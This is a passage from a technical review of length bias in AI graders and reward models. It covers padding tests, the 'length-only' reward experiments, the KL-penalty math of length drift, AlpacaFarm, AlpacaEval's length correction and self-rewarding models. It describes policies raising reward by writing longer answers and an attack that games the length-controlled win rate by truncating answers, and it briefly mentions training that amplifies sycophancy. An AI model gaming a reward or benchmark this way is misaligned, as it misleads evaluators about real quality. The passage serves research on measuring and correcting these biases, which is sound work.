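Soumik tested only models from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared two older graders with five models released in 2026. It used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reach the same correct result. One answer is clearer and more coherent, so it should win. The researchers padded the weaker answer in one test and the better answer in another. The table shows how often each grader still chose the better answer.

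| Grader | No padding | Weaker answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

As in the 2023 reports, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored whichever answer was padded. The five newer models penalized padding, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points when the better answer was padded. The verbosity bias reported in 2023 is therefore a property of particular models, not of AI graders in general. The older tests could not have detected this penalty. In the repeated-list test, a grader that marks padding down too heavily gets a perfect result.

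It is less clear whether the penalty is an error. The better answer was better only in its clarity, which padding reduces, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. The prompt also told the graders to ignore length. They evidently still treated padded and unpadded answers differently, but without a trial that omits the instruction, it is impossible to tell whether the instruction made them harsher on padding.

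Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Most of these models resembled the newer graders but penalized padding less. Clef Flash instead favored padded answers. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 86 percent when the weaker answer was padded and rose to 97 percent when the better one was. When the better answer was padded and the verdict stayed the same, the probability still moved by more than 0.10 in 21 percent of cases. Counting verdicts misses these shifts, but they would affect the policy's training if developers used the probability as a reward.

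The five newer graders also had little position bias on pairs of real user questions and answers. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the prompt, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Other recent models still have position bias on longer texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used pieces of creative writing that averaged about 3,500 tokens. Swapping the order reversed 11 percent of Kimi-K2.6's verdicts, 46 percent of GPT-5.2's and 62 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

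Two other studies from late 2026 looked at answers of naturally varying length, with differing results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, AI graders ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher for each doubling of its length. The study compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model had written them and where they appeared, but it did not hold content fixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulated conversations with dissatisfied customers, GPT-5 did not give higher scores to service agents that wrote more. However, a difficult complaint may take more words and still end badly, which could hide a preference for length.

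Texts often become too long because they include accurate material that doesn't answer the question, and padding experiments also leave this out. Chen and colleagues describe a request for help simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general software commands and related topics, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. They attribute the high score to the answer's broad coverage and tidy structure rather than its length itself.

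## How a reward model turns a preference for length into longer outputs

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied how training turns a slight preference for length into much longer answers. They trained policies on three datasets, estimated how much of the gain in reward came with extra length, and then changed one part of the procedure at a time to find which one made the answers longer.

### Three datasets and their labels

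The first dataset, WebGPT, has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose the better of two long answers to a general question. From the second, Stack, the team used 100,000 pairs of answers posted on StackExchange's technical question sites, counting the answer with more upvotes as the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, and the prompt used to generate each reply determines its label.

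In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made these labels by giving a model two versions of each prompt, one with a note in parentheses asking for a helpful reply and one with a note asking for an unhelpful reply. The reply to the first version automatically counted as the winner. No grader read the replies, unlike in Lee and colleagues' AI labelling. Yang and colleagues chose this method because two replies to the same prompt are often about equally good, and a weak grader's choice between them is then mostly noise. They also had a grader relabel the same pairs and compared the policies trained on each set of labels. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the automatic labels in 86 percent of helpfulness comparisons when a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, but in only 47 percent when a 30-billion-parameter model did.

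Yang and colleagues worded the two prompts as similarly as possible so that the replies would differ mainly in helpfulness, but the replies also differed in length. The longer reply wins in 63 percent of the RLCD pairs, a larger share than in the other two datasets. No grader judged these pairs, so the difference probably arises because a model writes more when asked to be helpful. When Yang and colleagues asked what Thomas Edison invented, the untrained model answered "An alkaline battery." The policy trained with RLCD wrote five sentences that all mentioned electric light and, between them, listed the phonograph, the power grid and the motion picture camera.

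Singhal and colleagues started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, and trained them with PPO and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04. The table shows the average length of answers to 500 new prompts per dataset. The last row gives the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People | Upvotes | Contrasting prompts |
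| Longer answer is the winner | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Baseline length (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Growth | 130% | 27% | 59% |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The growth on Stack looks modest only because the researchers cut every answer off at about 256 tokens. An average of 257 means nearly all answers reached the limit, and the WebGPT average is not far below it. WebGPT's labels favor longer answers the least, but its reward model has the strongest correlation with length and its policy's outputs grew the most. A developer therefore can't predict how much outputs will lengthen just by counting how often the longer answer wins in the training data.

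### How much of the reward came with length

When longer answers score higher, a policy can raise its reward by writing more, by writing better answers of the same length, or by doing both. To separate these, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so if the policy's answers score higher there than the baseline's, something other than length must be responsible. The average of these differences is the *non-length reward gain*:

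$$\text{NRG} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_k^{\,\text{PPO}}$ and $\bar r_k^{\,\text{SFT}}$ are the average rewards of the policy's and the baseline's answers in bucket $k$, $n_k$ is the number of answers in that bucket from both models together, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The following table uses invented numbers, with 100 answers from each model.

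| Length in tokens | Baseline answers | Average reward | Policy answers | Average reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The average reward rises by 0.55. The non-length gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0) / 200, or 0.10, which is 18 percent of the total. The other 0.45 comes from the policy writing 50 fewer answers in the shortest bucket and 50 more in the longest.

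In the real experiment, the non-length share was 2 percent on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the policy's answers were so much longer than the baseline's that few length buckets contained both. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with policies trained under a KL penalty three times as large, whose answer lengths overlapped more with the baseline's. The shares were then 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack. Stack may have the highest share because its answers had little room to grow before reaching the length limit, or because a technical answer's score depends more on qualities other than length.

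The method assigns to length all the reward that comes with longer answers, including any reward for being more complete, so a low share doesn't show that the extra length was worthless. One WebGPT prompt asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate. The baseline chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained at length why the other options were wrong. Another prompt asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The baseline gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy added safety concerns, medical conditions and lifestyle changes, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Both answers became much longer, but only the one about the magnet became clearly better.

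### A reward based only on length

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$ and $L$ is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 120, an answer of 60 tokens scores 0.5, one of 120 tokens scores 1, and one of 180 tokens scores 0.5 again. PPO and the KL penalty stayed the same. AI graders then compared the resulting policies with the baseline. The table gives each policy's win rate and, in brackets, its average length in tokens. The last row gives the results of taking eight answers from the baseline and keeping the longest, without any training.

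| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight baseline answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On all three datasets, the length-only reward produced about the same win rates as the reward learned from thousands of preference labels. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

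The AI graders' preference for longer text could fully explain the results on Stack, where all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57 to 59 percent of comparisons. On WebGPT and RLCD, training on length must also have changed what the policy wrote, because the longest of eight baseline answers were longer than the length-only policy's answers but did no better than ordinary baseline answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty caused this change. Repetitive text is improbable under the baseline and so incurs a large penalty, while adding description lets the policy reach the target length with a smaller one. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer still but their win rates fell to 53 and 51 percent, which supports this explanation.

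The experiment shows that a win rate from AI graders can rise as much as it does in ordinary training even when the reward contains no information about quality. Because no people judged the answers, it doesn't show whether readers would have been equally satisfied with both policies.

### Which part of training causes the growth

Singhal and colleagues' results are evidence against the older view that PPO itself makes answers longer. They trained a reward model for harmlessness whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because short refusals are usually harmless. PPO with this reward did not make the answers longer, so PPO is not enough to cause the growth. DPO, which doesn't involve PPO, raised the average length to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD, so PPO is not necessary for it either.

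Changes to the PPO stage shortened the answers but never brought them down to the baseline's length. The researchers tried tripling the KL penalty, leaving out long answers during training, subtracting a penalty for length, and rescaling the rewards by their recent mean and standard deviation. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and leaving out long answers worked only on WebGPT; in the other cases the reward didn't rise during training. Every policy that trained successfully ended with a lower reward than the standard one.

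On WebGPT, making answers about 100 tokens shorter had little effect on the AI graders' preferences. The policy with rescaled rewards averaged 128 tokens and the one trained without long answers averaged 127, compared with 230 for the standard policy. Against the standard policy, they won 49 and 48 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from a tie. On RLCD, every policy trained with a changed PPO stage lost significantly to the standard policy, with win rates of 41 to 44 percent.

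Changes to the reward model's training data had larger effects. In one method, the researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. In another, they added pairs containing one answer to the question and one answer to a different question, and labeled the relevant answer as the winner. The table shows how often each reward model picked the right answer on test pairs, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

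| Training data for the reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On Stack, balancing worked well. The new policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with the baseline's 203, and won 57 percent of comparisons with the standard policy. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model that was barely better than chance, and the researchers report no policy trained with it. Apparently the original model had learned little from those labels apart from length, although the balanced model also had fewer examples to learn from.

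The RLCD result is puzzling because the correlation hardly changed even though the longer reply no longer won more often in the training data. This may be because the researchers measured the correlation on new answers from the baseline. If the reward model had learned to reward concrete detail, and the baseline's more detailed answers were also longer, the scores would still rise with length. Random pairs also had an odd effect on RLCD. They reduced the correlation to 0.43, yet the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under the standard reward model.

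To look for an explanation in how the reward models learned, Singhal and colleagues trained each one for five passes through the data and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the loser's in every pair. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. When the model scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually longer if it was the winner and nearly always longer if it was the loser. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length gain.

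The researchers conclude that a few easy examples, in which length predicts the winner, have an outsized effect on the reward model. But removing such examples did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the pairs with small score differences, about half the data, still had a correlation of 0.67 between length and reward on WebGPT. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

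### Why a slight preference causes a large drift

People chose the longer WebGPT answer only 56 percent of the time, but training more than doubled the length of the answers. The reason lies in the quantity that training maximizes, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the baseline. For a fixed reward, the policy that achieves the maximum has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

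Under the optimal policy, the probability of each answer is its baseline probability times an exponential of its reward, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the baseline as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

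The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

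where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is the average over the policy's own answers. The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only if $\pi$ is the same as $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

The exponential makes the preference much stronger. Suppose one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it should win only 52.5 percent of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its probability relative to the other answer by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7. If its reward is 0.5 higher, it should win 62 percent of comparisons, and the factor is about 148.

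To see what this does to length, suppose that the reward is

$$r = q + bL$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens, $q$ is the part of the reward that reflects quality, and $b$ is the length bias, the extra reward per token at equal quality. Suppose also that, among the baseline's answers to a given prompt, $L$ and $q$ are jointly Gaussian: both follow bell curves, and any relationship between them is a straight line plus noise. One can then write $q = cL + e$, where $c = \mathrm{Cov}(L,q)/\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is the slope of the line and $e$ is the part of quality that has nothing to do with length. The multiplier becomes

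$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{(b+c)L/\beta}\; e^{e/\beta}$$

In the last factor, the exponent contains the variable $e$ just defined. Because this variable is independent of length, the factor makes better answers more common at every length but doesn't affect how common each length is. The other factor changes the distribution of lengths. If the baseline's lengths have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the new distribution is proportional to

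$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{(b+c)L}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(L-\mu-(b+c)s^2/\beta\big)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

This is a bell curve with the same width and a mean that is $(b+c)s^2/\beta$ higher. Writing $s^2$ as $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ and replacing $c$ by its definition gives the length drift:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,q) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\beta}$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* contains a more general version for several features at once. The result does not depend entirely on the bell curve. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how training makes models more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that when training pressure is weak, the average of any bounded feature changes by approximately its covariance with the reward among the baseline's answers, divided by $\beta$. Length is bounded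 whenever the number of tokens is limited.

### A worked example

If a baseline's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 30 tokens, then $\mathrm{Var}(L) = 900$. With $b = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(L,q) = 3$, the bias adds 0.01 × 900 / 0.1 = 90 tokens to the average length, and quality adds 3 / 0.1 = 30. An average of 100 tokens would rise to 220.

A bias of 0.01 per token is not extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that is 40 tokens longer than an equally good one would win 60 percent of comparisons. A covariance of 3 is also modest, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 between length and quality if quality has a standard deviation of 0.5.

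With these values, the correlation between length and the total reward is 0.63, within the range that Singhal and colleagues measured. But the correlation and the drift of 120 tokens would be the same if the reward model had no bias ($b = 0$) and the covariance between length and quality were 12. We therefore can't tell from the drift or the correlation how much of the growth is due to bias. Estimating $b$ requires tests like those with padded answers.

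### How well the formula fits real training

The formula predicts that tripling $\beta$ cuts the drift to a third. Singhal and colleagues' policies with the larger KL penalty allow a rough check of this.

| | Drift with coefficient 0.04 | Predicted with 0.12 | Observed with 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 130 tokens | 43 | 20 |
| Stack | 54 tokens | 18 | 47 |
| RLCD | 35 tokens | 12 | 38 |

The drift fell sharply only on WebGPT, where it fell by more than predicted. The limit of 256 tokens may explain the result on Stack, because it hides how long the answers would have grown under the weaker penalty. The limit can't explain why the answers on RLCD did not get shorter at all.

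Real training can depart from the formula for several reasons. The formula describes the best possible policy, but PPO approaches this policy gradually, and Singhal and colleagues stopped after 150 to 200 steps. A policy also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can't adjust each prompt's answers independently.

The assumptions about length are more doubtful for a large drift than for a small one. In the worked example, the drift of 120 tokens is four standard deviations. If the baseline's answer lengths followed a bell curve, only about three answers in 100,000 would be at least that much longer than average, so the prediction depends on the far tail, where the real distribution may be quite different. The reward may also stop rising with length, or depend on it differently for answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong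 optimization pressure, a few rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of a change.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, even though the reward model still ranks every pair of answers in the same order. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that the common practice of rescaling rewards during training therefore changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Two developers who both report a coefficient of 0.1 may be applying penalties of quite different effective strength.

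### Reward models since 2025

The scores of more recent reward models tend to correlate less with length than those of 2023 models. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a method for generating training data, reports a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The highest-scoring answers were 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones, and the longest answer scored highest on 31 percent of prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the scores, which may be right, but a smaller factor can still cause drift. In the worked example, lowering the correlation from 0.63 to 0.31 and changing nothing else would still leave a drift of about 59 tokens.

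A correlation between length and reward across different prompts can also mislead. A policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, so its drift in length depends on the correlation among those answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* measured both correlations for five reward models, one older and four recent, on a set of general instructions. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 across prompts but only 0.10 within them.

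The same paper reports a training run with one of the recent reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and no correction for length. The policy's average length rose about 6 percent, from 192 to 204 tokens. The researchers used a newer update rule called GRPO, limited answers to 256 tokens during training, and started from a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Any of these could have limited the growth, so the reward model may not be the only reason it was small.

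Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same five reward models for length bias with school mathematics problems. They had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, and checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of about 184 words. The older model, based on DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was long. Several newer models did worse and sometimes scored the short incorrect solution higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think such selection can create the opposite bias.

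Yet three of the four newer models gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers in the *Reward Bias Substitution* test, where the answers varied naturally in length. The formula allows both results. A reward model with a negative $b$ penalizes padding, but if longer answers to the same prompt tend to be better, $\mathrm{Cov}(L,q)$ can outweigh the penalty. A policy trained on such a reward would still write longer answers.

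## AlpacaFarm and self-rewarding models: when similar graders train and test

Singhal and colleagues raised win rates with a reward that measured only length, not quality. Such misleading gains are more likely when similar graders supply both the training labels and the test verdicts. If both graders prefer longer answers, training makes the answers longer and testing counts the extra length as an improvement. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project, allows a check on this because its developers also collected human labels and verdicts.

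### A simulator for human feedback

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap substitute for human annotators so that researchers could compare training methods. It consists of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003). When the simulator labels training data, it flips a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. The same 13 annotators, without the flips, then test the trained policies.

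The supervised baseline was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. It wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and both the simulator and paid crowdworkers labeled the pairs. The team trained reward models on these labels and used them for PPO and for *best-of-n selection*, which needs no further training because the baseline writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The team then measured win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

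The paper's main text gives average lengths of 278 characters for the baseline, 570 characters for best-of-16 and 637 tokens for PPO. "Tokens" must be a mistake, because the team limited answers to 300 tokens and the appendix lists the same PPO figure in characters. Best-of-16 doubled the length, and PPO multiplied it by 2.3. The PPO figure comes from a checkpoint after 20 steps, but the best policy in simulation came from step 40, so its answers were probably longer.

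The table gives average lengths in characters, where the appendix lists them.

| | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 277.5 | 277.5 |
| Best-of-4 | 478.7 | 483.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 565.2 | 570.5 |
| Best-of-128 | 680.0 | 704.7 |
| PPO, 20 steps | – | 637.7 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683.1 | – |
| PPO, 80 steps | 623.7 | 863.4 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 495.6 | – |

Best-of-n selection gives the cleanest comparison of human and simulated labels because only the reward model differs. The average output lengths are within 4 percent of each other, which agrees with Google's finding that human and AI labels led to similar growth in length. People and simulated annotators also preferred the longer answer at similar rates, 62 and 64 percent.

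The PPO policies differ much more in length at 80 steps, but the team tuned the KL penalty separately for each, using a coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The difference in length may therefore have little to do with who supplied the labels. With human labels, the answers also became shorter after step 40, so the measured drift depends on when training stops.

### A gain that human judges did not confirm

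Training with PPO on simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent when simulated annotators judged the outputs. When people judged the same kind of policy, it won 43 percent of comparisons, compared with 44 percent for the baseline. PPO on human labels won 55 percent with human judges.

Length bias in the simulated annotators can't be the whole explanation, because the crowdworkers preferred longer answers almost as often. The crowdworkers may have noticed errors that the simulated annotators missed. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the baseline answered in one sentence that the German people did. The policy trained on simulated labels wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The crowdworkers' guidelines asked them to consider accuracy, so such inventions would count against a long answer.

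The random flips also caused some of the harm. A policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without added noise, won 50 percent of comparisons judged by humans. AI labels could therefore produce a real improvement, though a smaller one than human labels did.

Two models that had only supervised training show a similar disagreement. One was trained on 52,000 examples, and its responses averaged 383 characters. The other, the baseline, was trained on 10,000 examples and averaged 278 characters. Simulated annotators gave the first model a higher win rate than the baseline (39.2 to 36.7 percent), while people gave it a lower one (40.7 to 44.3 percent). Each figure has an error of about 1.7 points, so this is weak evidence. Length alone didn't win comparisons, since LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning averaged 950 characters and won 11 percent in simulation.

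The formula for length drift shows how much a shared bias can add to a measured gain. Suppose the training reward is $q + bL$, as before, and the test grader's score is $q + b'L$, where $b'$ is its own length bias. If quality and length are unrelated among the baseline's answers, training increases the average length by $b\,\mathrm{Var}(L)/\beta$. The test grader then raises the policy's average score by

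$$b'\,\Delta L = \frac{b\,b'\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\beta}$$

for length alone. In the earlier worked example, length bias made the answers 90 tokens longer. A test grader with the same bias of 0.01 per token adds 0.9 points, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of 71 percent. With half the bias, the win rate would be 61 percent, and with none it would stay at 50.

The inflation depends on the product of the two graders' length biases, so it also occurs when both prefer short answers. Training then shortens the answers, and the shorter answers score higher on the test. Human graders can cause the same inflation. The same pool of crowdworkers labelled AlpacaFarm's human training data and judged the resulting policies, so their preference for longer answers may account for part of the 11-point gain from human labels.

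AlpacaFarm's main validation would not reveal a length bias shared by people and simulated annotators. AlpacaFarm ranked 11 systems in simulation and with human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. If both groups favor length, methods that lengthen answers will be near the top of both rankings.

### The length-controlled win rate

The 805 test instructions became the basis of AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which an AI grader compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its designers didn't adjust for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. The leaderboard turned out to be easy to game with longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a "length-controlled" win rate, which adjusts for answer length.

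They fitted a logistic regression to the grader's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to instruction $x$. The term $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in the models' general strength. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

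The middle term represents the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, $\mathrm{sd}$, then applies $\tanh$, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, and an answer three standard deviations longer gets 0.995, so extra length has less and less effect. The fitted coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets the size of the effect.

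When the lengths are equal, the middle term is zero. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction without it:

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For example, suppose the strength term is −0.5, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1 and the instruction term is 0. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's would win about 57 percent of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate would be 38 percent. The formula, unlike Google's simpler adjustment by length ratio, gives consistent results when the two models are swapped and accounts for differences between instructions.

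To test whether developers could still game the score, the researchers asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows some of the resulting win rates in percent, with the raw figure before the length-controlled one.

| Model | Asked to be concise | Standard prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
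| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, the adjustment nearly eliminates the benefit of asking for detail. Claude 2.1 still gains five points, and the gap between GPT-3.5's concise and detailed answers widens slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Some of these differences may be deserved, since asking for detail can also improve the content. Averaged over the models, the normalized standard deviation across the three prompts falls from 25 to 10 percent.

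A developer could also try to exploit the length correction. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the short answers' length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the adjusted rate was 25.9 percent. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2 percent, so the attack still partly worked.

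Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Arena's voters also tend to favor longer answers, which makes their ranking an imperfect standard for a length correction. Like the simpler methods, the regression removes credit for useful content that makes an answer longer.

### Models that grade their own answers

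The overlap between grader and policy is greatest when they are the same model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started with supervised training of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times out of 5, and the three scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO and repeated the procedure with the improved model.

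This is preference optimization rather than online reinforcement learning. With PPO, the policy keeps writing new answers during training and receives a reward for each. DPO works through a fixed set of pairs and minimizes, for each one,

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

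where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one from which training starts. This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. The self-rewarding model writes new answers only between rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, nevertheless classes repeated DPO as on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current answers.

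The average response length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 after supervised training to 1,552 after one round of DPO and 2,552 after two. The paper gives no unit, but lengths on this benchmark are normally in characters. The raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 percent. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to this increase, but they give no length-controlled figures. On school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent over the two rounds.

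The researchers confirmed the direction of the improvement by comparing answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Later models had a larger advantage over a supervised baseline, but the test was small, and human judges can favor length too. The model also became a slightly better grader, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7 percent of pairs after two rounds, up from 78.7 percent, but this evidently did not stop its answers from getting longer.

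The winning answers need not be much longer than the losing ones for DPO to have a large effect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

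Suppose that only length distinguishes winners from losers, that the lengths of winners, losers and reference answers all follow bell curves of the same width, and that winners are on average $\delta$ characters longer than losers. The logarithm of the ratio then rises linearly with length, and the policy's average length increases by $\delta/\beta$. With Yuan and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1, a difference of 46 characters would be enough to produce the 460-character growth observed in the first round. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, so the actual difference was probably larger.

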